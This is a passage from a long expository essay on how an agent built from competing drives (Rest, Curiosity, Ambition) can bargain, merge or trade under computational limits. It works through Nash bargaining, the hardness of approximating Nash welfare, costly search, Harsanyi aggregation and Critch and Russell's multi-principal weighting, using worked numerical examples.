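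The third row describes a payment system that stops working if some of the drives leave. Suppose certain pairs of drives could leave together and get 1 each. A pair leaves only if both members gain, so the others can keep it by paying 1 to either member. To keep every pair on a limited budget, they need a small set of drives that includes at least one member of each pair. Finding such a set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

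A division in the core is easy to find when every drive adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Suppose Rest, Curiosity and Ambition each hold a resource the others lack. One project, worth 6, needs the resources of Rest and Curiosity, and another, worth 4, needs all three. The drives can join one at a time, with each receiving what it adds to the total. If Rest joins first and Ambition last, Rest gets 0, Curiosity gets 6 and Ambition gets 4. If they join in the reverse order, Rest gets all 10. Both divisions are in the core. This method finds a stable division quickly, but who gets what depends on the order, and the drives must be able to make side payments.

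### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that chooses a single division. For each drive, take its gain over the disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of these gains. Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

- The deal is Pareto-optimal.
- Parties in identical positions get equal gains.
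- Changing the scale of one party's utilities doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

David and John still had to bargain over how often David should waive his veto under the pizza contract. If David waives it with probability p and John always waives his, David gains 0.2 − 0.3p and John gains 0.6p − 0.1.

| David's probability | David's gain | John's gain | Product |
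|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5/12 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.01125 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Nash bargaining solution is 5/12. If we multiply all of John's utilities by ten, every product in the table becomes ten times larger, so 5/12 still has the largest product. The Nash solution therefore avoids Wentworth's objection that utilities have no common scale. A rule that maximized the sum of the gains would choose 2/3 with the current utilities, but 1/6 if we divided John's utilities by ten.

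The rule doesn't require side payments. If the drives can make them, the product of their gains is highest when the total is as high as possible and every drive gains the same amount. Once winner determination is solved and the disagreement points are known, dividing the gains takes only simple arithmetic.

### Why divisible goods are easy

Suppose Rest holds the morning and half the evening, Curiosity holds the other half of the evening, and they can split the hours into any fractions but can't make side payments. Rest values the morning at 1 and the evening at 3, and Curiosity the reverse, so their disagreement points are 2.5 and 0.5. A product is highest when the sum of its logarithms is highest, so the drives maximize

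ln(Rest's value − 2.5) + ln(Curiosity's value − 0.5)

and the fractions of each hour must add up to 1. The best division gives Rest the whole evening and a sixth of the morning, so Rest gains 0.67 and Curiosity gains 2. Equilibrium prices would have given Rest only the evening, for gains of 0.5 and 2.5.

This is a convex program, which computers can solve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time because the search can't get stuck at a division that isn't the best. Suppose a better division exists than the one the drives are considering. They can also choose any mixture of the two. If every drive's utility is concave, the sum of logarithms is too, so even a small step towards the better division is an improvement. Drives that keep taking improving steps will therefore approach the best division. As with equilibrium prices, the concavity condition excludes Curiosity's four-hour experiment.

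If values are additive, drives with indivisible items can use the same program, provided they accept lotteries.

### Multiplying values of indivisible items

Without lotteries or side payments, the problem is hard even for two drives that want the same things. Suppose both value six items at 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and neither gets anything without a deal. The items are worth 10 in total, so the product of the drives' values is highest if each gets 5. One drive can take the 3 and a 2, and the other can take the rest, for a product of 25. A split of 6 and 4 gives 24.

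A product of 25 is possible exactly when the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Like the knapsack problem, it is hard only when the numbers are large.

Researchers measure how close fast methods come to the best product using Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the drives' values. For two drives, this is the square root of the product, so the even split above has a Nash welfare of 5. According to *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), Lee proved that, with additive values, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare unless P = NP, and Cole and Gkatzelis gave the first fast method that guarantees a fixed fraction of it.

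The table shows results as of 2026 for drives with equal weight. Each figure is a share of the maximum Nash welfare, and none relies on side payments.

| Values | Best known guarantee | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Slightly over 69% | About 93% |
| Diminishing returns | 28% | 63% |
| Fractionally subadditive | Some fixed share | 63% |
| Subadditive | Some fixed share | 50%, even for two drives |

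*A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) gives the guarantee for additive values, which is the first improvement in more than eight years. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the results in the other rows. The limits in the first two rows assume that P ≠ NP. Those in the last two rows hold even with unlimited computation, unless the method makes exponentially many queries about the drives' values.

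The most recent limit for additive values, also by Viswanathan, is in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026). It relies on the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim that a certain labelling puzzle is NP-hard to solve even approximately. The proof uses large items that every drive wants, enough for two thirds of the drives, and many small items, each wanted by only four drives. The small items should go to drives without a large one, but a small item is wasted if all four drives that want it have large ones. If the large items are assigned at random, the chance of this is (2/3)^4, or 16/81. In some cases, choosing carefully who gets the large items avoids almost all of this waste, but finding out whether such a choice exists is NP-hard under the conjecture. Wasting 16/81 of the small items lowers the Nash welfare by about 7%.

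This construction needs a very large number of drives. For two or three drives with additive values, rounding the values can get arbitrarily close to the best product.

With complementary values, fast methods can't guarantee any share of the best possible product of the drives' values when there are many drives. Suppose each drive gets value only from certain pairs of items. One drive with a value of 0 makes the product 0, so a method that guaranteed any share would have to satisfy every drive whenever that was possible. That is a version of three-dimensional matching, which is NP-complete. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves a similar result for drives that value an extra item at least as much when they already hold more.

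Another rule is to make the worst-off drive's value as high as possible, but this may be just as hard to apply. Chen and colleagues report that guaranteeing more than half of the best result under this rule is NP-hard, even with additive values. The rule also requires measuring the drives' values on a common scale, because it compares them.

### Measuring gains from what the drives already have

All the guarantees in the table measure each drive's value from zero, but a drive that already holds something cares about how much it gains from a deal. Suppose each of two drives holds items worth 8 and could have 10 after a deal. The current division already has 80% of the best Nash welfare, so a method that guarantees 69% could return that same division, or one that a drive would veto.

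Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any share of the best product of gains, even for two drives with additive values. This follows from the earlier trade in which drive A had one large item and drive B had six small ones. Both drives gained only if A received small items worth exactly 9, and then each gained 0.5, for a product of 0.25. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best product would have to find items worth 9 whenever they existed, which would solve the subset-sum problem. Side payments would again remove the difficulty.

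### The cost of knowing the disagreement point

Under the veto rule, the agent keeps what it has if there is no deal, so each drive's disagreement point is the value of its current holdings, which is usually easy to compute. But if a drive can act alone when talks fail, its disagreement point is the value of the best plan it could carry out alone. Sandholm and colleagues define the payoff of an agent that opts out this way as the value of a one-member coalition, and finding that value may require solving a hard optimization problem.

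Suppose Curiosity has ten hours of its own and three possible projects. One takes six hours and is worth 9, and the other two take five hours each and are worth 7 each. If Curiosity starts with the project that gives the most value per hour, it chooses the six-hour one, has too little time left for another, and gets 9. Doing both five-hour projects would give it 14. The best choice is easy to see with three projects, but choosing among many is a knapsack problem.

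Suppose Curiosity and Rest could earn 24 together, Rest would get 6 alone, and the two can make side payments. The Nash bargaining solution divides the gain from cooperating equally.

| Curiosity's estimate of what it would get alone | Gain to divide | Curiosity gets | Rest gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

If Curiosity underestimates its disagreement point by 5, it loses 2.5 in the division. It also accepts 13.5 when it could have had 14 alone, so the deal isn't a Pareto improvement, although both drives believe it is.

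Curiosity can avoid a bad deal without solving its own problem exactly. If it assumes it can do part of a project, its best plan is the six-hour project and four fifths of a five-hour one, for a value of 14.6. No plan made of whole projects can be worth more, so any share above 14.6 is certain to be a gain. This bound is enough to show that a share of 16 is acceptable, but confirming that 16 is the Nash bargaining share requires the exact disagreement point.

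## What should drives do when thinking itself is costly?

Curiosity made a bad bargain with Rest because it planned its ten hours too hastily. A little more planning would have helped, but planning uses time and energy that the agent could use for something else. If thinking takes enough time and energy, the drives do better to stop before they have found every good trade.

In 1961, George Stigler worked out how many sellers a buyer should ask for a price before buying. The buyer should keep adding sellers until the expected saving from one more no longer covers the cost of asking. The same rule works for drives looking for deals. Suppose they examine possible deals one at a time and can always go back to the best one so far. Each deal's total worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and examining a deal costs 0.2.

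If the drives must decide in advance how many deals to examine, they should choose six. The best of n deals is worth 10n/(n + 1) on average, so the sixth deal adds 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 lost by examining it, while the seventh adds only 0.18. The best of six deals is worth 8.57 on average, and subtracting 1.2 for examining them leaves 7.37.

The drives can do better by deciding after each deal whether to keep looking. If the best deal so far is worth b, the next one beats it with probability (10 − b)/10, and when it does, the gain averages (10 − b)/2. The expected gain from another look is therefore (10 − b)²/20, which falls to 0.2, the cost of a look, when b is 8. So the drives should accept the first deal worth 8 or more. Finding one takes five looks on average, which cost 1 in total. The deal they accept is worth 9 on average, so they net 8.

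When the drives stop searching, the next deal still has, on average, a one-in-ten chance of beating the one they have. An agent that follows the best policy will therefore regularly miss Pareto improvements, but searching longer would make its average outcome worse if the computation used in searching counts against that outcome.

To use this rule, the drives must also know what deals are available. If the best one were worth only 7, drives that waited for an 8 would search forever.

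### Deciding how long to think

Calculating the threshold of 8 also used computational resources. The agent could first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, but this takes another calculation, and so on without end, which is called the regress problem.

Herbert Simon argued that people take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, and that they adjust their standard as they learn how easy it is to meet. "Accept the first deal worth 8 or more" is a rule of this kind. An agent could reach a similar standard without calculating it by starting with a guess, raising it when good deals come quickly and lowering it when they don't.

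An agent can also estimate only what the next step of thinking will bring, which usually takes little computation but can make the agent stop too early. In the market for holidays, bikes and cameras, buyers ended up with 4,800, 5,000 or 5,400, depending on how thoroughly they searched. Suppose each extra round of search takes 250 off a buyer's total. A buyer who looks one round ahead expects to gain only 200 and stops, but one who looks two rounds ahead expects to gain 600 and lose 500, and so continues.

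Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a third answer in the 1990s, called bounded optimality. They ask which program would do best on the agent's computer, given the situations the agent will face and the time the program takes to run, rather than how long the agent should think about each decision. Any time spent deciding how to think counts as part of the program's running time, so there is no regress.

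Suppose one program stores the threshold 8 and another recalculates the expected gain after every deal, which uses up an extra 0.05 each time. Each look then takes 0.25 off the second program's gain, so its best threshold is 7.76 and it also nets 7.76 on average, compared with 8 for the first. Finding the best program also takes computation, but a designer or evolution can do it in advance, and the agent can then use the program many times. A weaker, "asymptotic" version of bounded optimality requires only that a program, run on a computer faster by some fixed factor, do as well as the best program on the original computer.

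Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, accept shortcuts like these for an agent on its own, as long as it performs reasonably well, but think they are dangerous when several agents interact. An agent that isn't using its best strategy has a reason to switch, and even a small change in its strategy can produce a very different result for the group.

### How the price of computation changes coalitions

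The coalition research in the last section mostly assumed that each group had already found its best joint plan. Sandholm and Lesser (1997) dropped this assumption in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*. In their theory, agents pay for computation and stop when improving the plan further would cost more than it gains. How much a group can gain then depends on its algorithm's performance profile, which describes how good the solution is after each amount of computing time.

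Suppose some identical drives have the following profiles.

| Minutes of planning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of one drive's own plan | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Worth of two drives' joint plan | 12 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 34 | 36 |

A joint plan for three drives starts at 15 and improves by 4.5 a minute for ten minutes, until it reaches 60. A group's value is the highest it can get after a deduction for each minute of planning. If the deduction is 3 a minute, for example, a single drive should plan for one minute and net 12 − 3 = 9.

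| Price per minute | One drive | Two drives | Three drives | Best structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 36 | 60 | All three together | 60 |
| 1 | 12 | 31 | 50 | All three together | 50 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | 30 | A pair and a single drive | 31 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 15 | Each drive alone | 24 |

When computation is free, the three drives should cooperate, but as the price rises, they do better in smaller groups.

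The price also affects whether the drives stay in their groups. With side payments, the best structure is stable at prices of 0, 1 and 6. At a price of 3, any two drives can get 22 together, so a stable division needs a total of at least 33. The drives can get only 31, so the core is empty.

The two-drive profile starts at 12, although two separate plans are worth 16 before any planning, so the joint algorithm begins with a worse plan than the drives already have. If it started by combining their separate plans and improved them at least as fast as the drives could alone, a larger group would never do worse than its parts. The best coalitions therefore depend on the algorithm as well as on what the drives want.

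Sandholm and Lesser tested their theory on vehicle routing, using real data from five dispatch centres. Each centre has its own vehicles and deliveries, and the centres can save mileage by pooling them. With only five centres, listing the coalitions is easy, but planning the routes for each one is an NP-complete problem. The instances were too large for any agent to solve optimally on the computers of the time.

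Sandholm and Lesser conclude that the performance profiles and the price of computation significantly affect which coalition structure is best and whether it is stable. A modern solver would have different profiles, so the coalitions that suited those five centres might not suit them now. The theory also assumes that agents know in advance how well their algorithms will do and can buy as much computation as they want.

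### Choosing what to think about

Larson and Sandholm study the opposite case, where thinking is free but time is limited. Two agents each have their own problem, and they could also pool their resources to solve a joint one. At each step until a deadline, each agent chooses whether to work on its own problem, the other's or the joint one. They don't communicate while they work. At the deadline, one of them offers the other a fixed amount for adopting its joint plan. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan.

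Suppose Rest makes the offer, Curiosity answers it, and both have the profiles in the table above. Curiosity should work only on its own plan. Rest will offer the least that Curiosity would accept, which is the value of Curiosity's own plan, so any time Curiosity spends on something else can only lower the offer. Larson and Sandholm prove that this is the best strategy for the agent that answers, whatever the profiles.

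Rest will use either the joint plan or its own plan, so it has no reason to divide its time between them. It compares what it could get alone with what it would keep from the joint plan after compensating Curiosity.

| Deadline | Joint plan | Curiosity's own plan | Rest would keep | Rest's own plan | Rest works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | Its own plan |
| 2 minutes | 26 | 14 | 12 | 14 | Its own plan |
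| 3 minutes | 31 | 15 | 16 | 15 | The joint plan |
| 5 minutes | 36 | 15 | 21 | 15 | The joint plan |

With three minutes each, the drives adopt the joint plan, worth 31, and never use the plan Curiosity made. If they had spent all six minutes on the joint plan, it would have been worth 36. With two minutes each, they make no deal and get 28 between them, when four minutes of joint planning would have given them 34. The drives can waste time this way even if they report the worth of every plan truthfully, because each chooses what to think about for its own benefit.

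The proposer may even work on the other side's problem. Usually an agent can't be sure how good a plan its algorithm will find, so Larson and Sandholm represent the algorithm's performance profile as a tree built from past runs. Each branch shows one way the solution might improve and how likely it is. An agent that runs the algorithm for a few steps learns which branch the current run is on.

Suppose the deadline is five minutes, and Curiosity's own plan is equally likely to end up worth 10 or 15. Rest has three main options:

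- **Offer 15.** Curiosity always accepts, and Rest keeps 36 − 15 = 21.
- **Offer 10.** Curiosity accepts half the time. Rest then keeps 26, and otherwise it falls back on its own unplanned 8, so it averages 17.
- **Spend the first minute on Curiosity's problem.** Suppose this shows which case it is. Rest has four minutes left for the joint plan, which will be worth 34. It keeps 24 or 19, so it averages 21.5.

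The third option is best for Rest, but it leaves the drives worse off by 2 in total. With a three-minute deadline, Rest would get only 13.5 from it, compared with 16 from planning jointly the whole time and offering 15.

Working out the best way to deliberate can take far more computation than the deliberation itself. If every point in the trees has two branches, a proposer with twenty steps could be in any of 242 million states of knowledge at the deadline. Larson and Sandholm's algorithm works backwards through all of them, but their model doesn't count this computation against the agent, so the regress problem comes up again. A drive could run the algorithm once and reuse the result on similar problems. If it knew exactly how its solutions would improve, the number of cases would grow only with the square of the number of steps.

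When neither agent knows who will make the offer, each has reason to prepare both to make it and to respond to it. Larson and Sandholm claim that in some of these cases, agents must choose at random what to work on, because any fixed choice would give one of them a reason to switch. But the conditions in their example can all hold only if both agents are indifferent between their options. Every fixed choice is then an equilibrium, so the claim needs a different example.

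Drives under the veto rule have less reason to waste effort this way, because Curiosity can't improve its disagreement point by planning alone. But Curiosity has no reason to help with the joint plan, because Rest will offer it only the minimum it would accept.

### Who pays for the search?

Suppose two drives always split gains evenly, and a deal between them is worth 10 in total. Only Curiosity can find the deal, and it would lose 6 by searching. Its share of the deal would be only 5, so it doesn't search, although the two drives together would gain 4 overall.

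Anderlini and Felli (1997), in *Costly Coasian Contracts*, analyze deals of this kind, where both parties must incur a cost before they can negotiate. They prove that a deal worth more than both costs combined still fails whenever one party's cost is greater than its share of the gain. Curiosity would search if it were going to get 7 of the 10, so the problem is that its share is too small to cover its search cost.

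If either drive could find the deal at a cost of 6, neither would search, for the same reason. If the cost were 4, each would search if the other didn't, but would prefer the other to do it. Anderlini and Felli show that in a case like this, one party always bears the cost if neither chooses at random. But drives that can't agree on which of them should search might well choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each searches with probability 1/5, and they find the deal only 36% of the time.

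Search usually comes in small steps. Anderlini and Felli prove that when two parties can each choose how much to put in, and each gets a fixed share of the gain, they always put in less than would be best for the two together. The earlier example of drives that examine deals at 0.2 each shows the size of the effect. Suppose one drive does all the looking and bears its full cost, while all the drives share the deal equally.

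| Drives sharing the deal | Searcher accepts a deal worth | Average deal | Average cost | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number that share the cost equally | 8 or more | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.17 or more | 8.59 | 0.71 | 7.88 |
| 10 | 3.68 or more | 6.84 | 0.32 | 6.52 |

With two drives, the agent loses little because the drive that searches for a trade stops only slightly too early. With ten, that drive does all the computation but gets only a tenth of any improvement, so it settles for a much worse trade.

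Anderlini and Felli caution that their model doesn't directly apply to the cost of thinking, because its parties know in advance exactly how much the deal is worth. They expect the general result to hold anyway. Drives looking for a deal don't know its worth until they find it, so the 10 in the example would have to be an average over many similar searches.

### What cost sharing repairs

Rest could agree beforehand to give Curiosity 3 for searching. Curiosity then gets 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 and Rest gets 5 − 3 = 2. Any transfer between 1 and 5 leaves both better off. In the same way, the ten drives could each cover a tenth of the cost of every look, and the searcher would go on until it found a deal worth 8.

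The drives need to make this agreement before the search. If they bargain afterwards, Curiosity has already spent its 6 and can't get it back by refusing a deal. If Rest can then make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer almost nothing, and Curiosity, expecting this, won't search. Anderlini and Felli examine seven bargaining procedures, including ones with many rounds of offers and counter-offers, in which the parties must bear some cost just before they make or answer each offer. The parties never reach a deal under any of these procedures, however small the costs are.

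*Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (2001) finds that even when the parties can reach an agreement, there is always another equilibrium in which they never do, and there are others in which they delay it for any length of time.

Negotiating an agreement to share costs may also take effort. Suppose each drive must spend 0.1 before they can discuss it. Rest knows that a payment of 1 is just enough to make Curiosity search, so it offers barely more than that. Curiosity then gains almost nothing from the agreement and can't recover its 0.1, so it never joins the discussion. The drives could first negotiate who pays for the discussion, but Anderlini and Felli (2006), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, conclude that bargaining can't solve this problem, because each new negotiation brings new costs that the parties must pay in advance.

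This argument depends on how hard the drives bargain. If Rest and Curiosity always split the net gain evenly, each gets 2 from the search and would give up 0.1 to arrange it. Drives that stay honest and never hold out for a larger share can therefore reach the agreement, as long as reaching it uses up less than they gain. They would still give up the 6 that the search itself takes.

The drives could also adopt one standing rule for all future searches, such as sharing the computation in proportion to the gain, which they would have to negotiate only once. A designer or evolution could instead build such a rule into the agent from the start, so that the drives never had to negotiate it.

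## Would merging the drives into one maximizer remove the cost?

In the last section, Curiosity wouldn't lose 6 by searching for a deal worth 10, because Rest would take half the gain. If the two drives merged into one agent with one utility function, that agent would compare 10 with 6 and search. The drives could merge by adopting a weighted sum of their utilities. With a weight of 1 on Rest and 2 on Curiosity, for example, an outcome worth 3 to Rest and 4 to Curiosity is worth 3 + 8 = 11 to the merged agent.

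### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum is the only option under a few conditions, which Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, summarizes. For drives, they are:

- Each drive ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The merged agent also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If every drive ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so does the merged agent (the Pareto principle).

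To see why, suppose two gambles give each drive the same expected utility. The merged agent must then be indifferent between them, so its expected utility depends only on the drives' expected utilities. A half-and-half mix of any two gambles gives each drive, and the merged agent, the average of its expected utilities from the two. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect choices, only a weighted sum always preserves averages in this way.

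If the merged agent chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum of the drives' utilities, and every weight is positive, that outcome is Pareto-optimal. A Pareto improvement would raise at least one drive's utility and lower none, so it would have a higher sum, which is impossible. If a drive has a weight of zero, the outcome may not be Pareto-optimal, because the agent might throw away an hour that only that drive wants.

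The drives' utilities have no common scale, and the weights supply one. If we multiply all of Curiosity's utilities by ten and divide its weight by ten, the merged agent makes the same choices.

The drives don't have to agree on exact weights. Danan shows that if the agent may leave some options unranked, a set of weightings can replace a single weighting. The agent then ranks one option at least as high as another only if it scores at least as high under every weighting in the set. If the set contains every possible weighting, the result is the veto rule.

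Suppose Rest starts with both hours in the two-hour example, and the drives agree only that Rest's share of the total weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Leaving both hours with Rest is worth at most 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while giving Curiosity the morning is worth 3 at any weights. The agent therefore gives Curiosity the morning, which Rest would have vetoed. It still doesn't rank "Rest has both" against "Curiosity has both", because which is better depends on the weight chosen within that range. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to groups whose members have incomplete preferences.

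### What merging saves

The merged agent can accept any change that raises the weighted sum, even if the change leaves one drive worse off, so it doesn't need side payments. It also doesn't need a pizza contract, because with equal weights it already ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

Dropping the vetoes also makes small trades more useful. In the three-way cycle with items x, y and z, no two drives could swap without one of them losing. A merged agent with equal weights can swap A's and B's items, which leaves the total at 3, and then swap B's and C's, which raises it to 6.

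A merged agent also needs no rule for dividing the gains, since the weights already determine what each drive gets. And its parts don't waste computation on separate plans, as Curiosity did on a plan that the drives never used.

Merging can also remove the cost of private information. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models the brain as an organization in which a coordinator gives limited resources to systems that each do a different task. The systems compete for resources, and only the system knows how much it needs. If all of them served one utility function, none would gain by exaggerating. But they would still have to send the information, so a narrow channel would remain a bottleneck.

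### The planning problem that remains

The merged agent still has to find the outcome with the highest weighted sum of the drives' values. In the integer program for winner determination, merging only multiplies the value of each offer by the weight of the drive that made it, so there are just as many combinations to search.

A merged agent that weights its drives equally still has to find the combination of offers with the highest total value. This is the winner determination problem, and the proof that it is NP-hard already assumes a complete list of honest offers, with no vetoes, private information or disagreement about shares. The limit on approximation for complementary values also applies, whether the values belong to many drives or to one agent with many projects.

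People with a single goal run into the same difficulty. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* reports that people failed to find the best answer in many instances of the knapsack problem. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* calls pure utility maximization computationally intractable as a general theory of real economic choices. Its animal experiments used problems simple enough for the animals to come close to maximizing.

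Merging can even make planning harder. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* notes that in standard reinforcement learning, where a learner uses rewards to work out what to do in each state, the computational burden grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Suppose three drives each track ten yes/no features, with none in common. If they plan separately, each has 1,024 states to consider, or 3,072 in all. A merged agent that plans over all thirty features has about 1.07 billion.

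A merged agent that can't search this thoroughly will miss some Pareto improvements. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if an agent departs from the Pareto principle by at most some amount, its utility function is within half that amount of some weighted sum of the drives' utility functions. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a single utility function over gambles. An agent that finds some deals and misses others may choose in a way that no utility function describes.

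### Weights that leave no drive worse off

With additive values, the merged agent gives each item to the drive with the highest weighted value for it. But the drives would have to agree to merge, and a drive with a veto will refuse if it expects to end up worse off. In the example with three drives and five items, the drives start with bundles worth 10, 10 and 6.

| Weights on drives 1, 2 and 3 | Drive 1 gets | Drive 2 gets | Drive 3 gets | Worse off than at the start |
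|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 28 | 4 | 6 | Drive 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 1 | 24 | 7 | 6 | Drive 2 |
| 1, 1.7, 1 | 8 | 17 | 6 | Drive 1 |

No set of weights solves this problem. The earlier division worth 33 left no drive worse off by giving drive 1 item 1 and drive 2 items 2, 3 and 5. For this division to maximize a weighted sum, drive 2's weight must be at least twice drive 1's, or drive 1 would get item 2. But it must also be at most 1.6 times drive 1's, or drive 2 would get item 1. Every other division that leaves no drive worse off also places conflicting requirements on the weights.

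Lotteries can protect every drive, but only with particular weights, such as the 1, 1.6 and 1 from the earlier lottery. With those weights, drives 1 and 2 tie for item 1, and the utility function has the same value however the agent breaks the tie. If the agent always favoured drive 1, drive 2 would get only 7. The merged agent therefore needs a tie-breaking rule as well as its utility function.

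The lottery also explains how the division worth 33 can be Pareto-optimal and yet maximize no weighted sum. That division, which gives the drives 16, 11 and 6, is Pareto-optimal only without gambles, and Harsanyi's theorem allows gambles. If drive 1 gets item 2 and a 60% chance of item 1, and drive 2 gets items 3 and 5 and the other 40% chance, the three drives' expected values are 17.6, 11 and 6.

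If lotteries aren't available, the agent could maximize the total subject to a rule that no drive may lose. But in the subset-sum trade, the agent could then give B the large item only if it found small items worth exactly 9 for A, so the search is NP-hard again. Without the rule, an agent that weights the drives equally gives B the large item without having to search the small ones.

Protecting every drive from loss also lowers the highest possible total, even when the search is easy. In the five-item example, the total falls from 38 to 35.2, or to 33 without lotteries.

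The drives could instead require only that no drive expects to lose over all the decisions the agent will ever face. A drive could then lose in one decision if it expected to make up the loss in others. Before agreeing on weights, though, the drives would have to forecast those decisions. To see what a proposed set of weights would give each drive, they would have to find the best outcome under those weights for each kind of decision. If values are complementary, each of these calculations can be a hard winner determination problem.

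### Drives with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the drives agree on how likely each outcome is. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that if they disagree, a policy that keeps the weights fixed as the agent learns is inadequate. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before dividing the cake.

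| Robot's rule | What it does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has less than 1/3 of the weight | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Alice has between 1/3 and 2/3 | Gives each half | 20 | 20 |
| Alice has more than 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Weights shift with the colour | Gives Alice a red cake and Bob a green one | 27 | 27 |

The last rule works like a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that any rule with fixed weights is worse than this one for at least one of the two. If Alice has exactly 1/3 of the weight, the robot can break a tie by colour, but she still expects at most 20.

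To get a Pareto-optimal policy, the agent estimates each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs. It then multiplies the party's weight by the probability the party assigned to everything the agent has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, Alice gave a 0.9 probability to the cake being red, Bob gave 0.1, and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

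A fixed weighted sum does work if the agent uses it to choose a complete plan before observing anything. Critch and Russell prove that, if the agent can randomize between plans, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes such a sum, with each party's expected utility calculated from that party's own beliefs. They also show that this is the same as planning for a single agent that doesn't know whether it is in Alice's world, with Alice's utility function, or in Bob's. The weights are the probabilities the agent gives to the two worlds, and it updates them as it learns.

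The result makes precise Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that drives with different forecasts could bet with each other. But merging the drives this way doesn't remove the computational burden. The merged agent has to store every drive's beliefs and utility function, track how well each drive has predicted events, and remember everything it has seen. If it makes twenty observations with two possible results each, a full plan covers about 2.1 million possible histories.

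The weights can also shift a lot. If Alice is right about three cakes in a row, and she and Bob are equally confident each time, her weight is 729 times his. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. A drive that got its veto back could refuse to honor the bets it lost.

If the drives share beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's original form holds. Drives that read the same memory may well share beliefs. Critch and Russell's theorem applies to parties that know one another's beliefs and still disagree.

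### When a divided agent does better

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analyze decision-making structures mathematically. They conclude that, under natural physiological limitations, the best possible system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole has a single purpose. Internal conflict is therefore not necessarily a defect, and it can arise even when natural selection acts only on the collective.

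Splitting a decision between drives could save memory. Suppose an animal can tell apart ten levels of food and ten levels of danger, and must either eat or flee. A table with the right action for every combination has 100 entries, but the animal's brain has room for only twenty. It could instead use ten entries for Hunger, which turns the food level into a push towards eating, and ten for Fear, which turns the danger level into a push towards fleeing. The animal then acts on the stronger push.

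If letting the drives compete gives the right answer in 92 of the 100 situations, it does much better than a single table that covers only twenty. Hunger still pushes for food when a predator is close, and in the other eight situations the wrong drive wins. Correcting those mistakes would take eight more entries, which the brain doesn't have room for.

We could also describe this animal as one agent that calculates two numbers and compares them, so whether it contains two agents depends partly on the definition of an agent. Livnat and Pippenger's result shows only that an optimal brain can contain conflict, not that it must or that the conflicts people notice in themselves arose this way.

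*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar paradox in Coase's theory of the firm. If competitive markets allocate resources best, it is odd that the firms trading in them aren't run as markets inside. Coase's answer was that using a market has its own costs, so a firm handles a transaction internally when that costs less than using the market.

For the same reason, an agent could merge just some of its drives. If Rest and Curiosity compete for the same hours and Ambition rarely conflicts with either, the agent might merge the first two and let Ambition bargain with the merged pair. With ten yes/no features per drive, it would have about a million states to plan for, instead of the billion it would have if it merged all three, but it could still miss trades between Ambition and the pair.

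## Is a trade that no one can find a failure of coherence?

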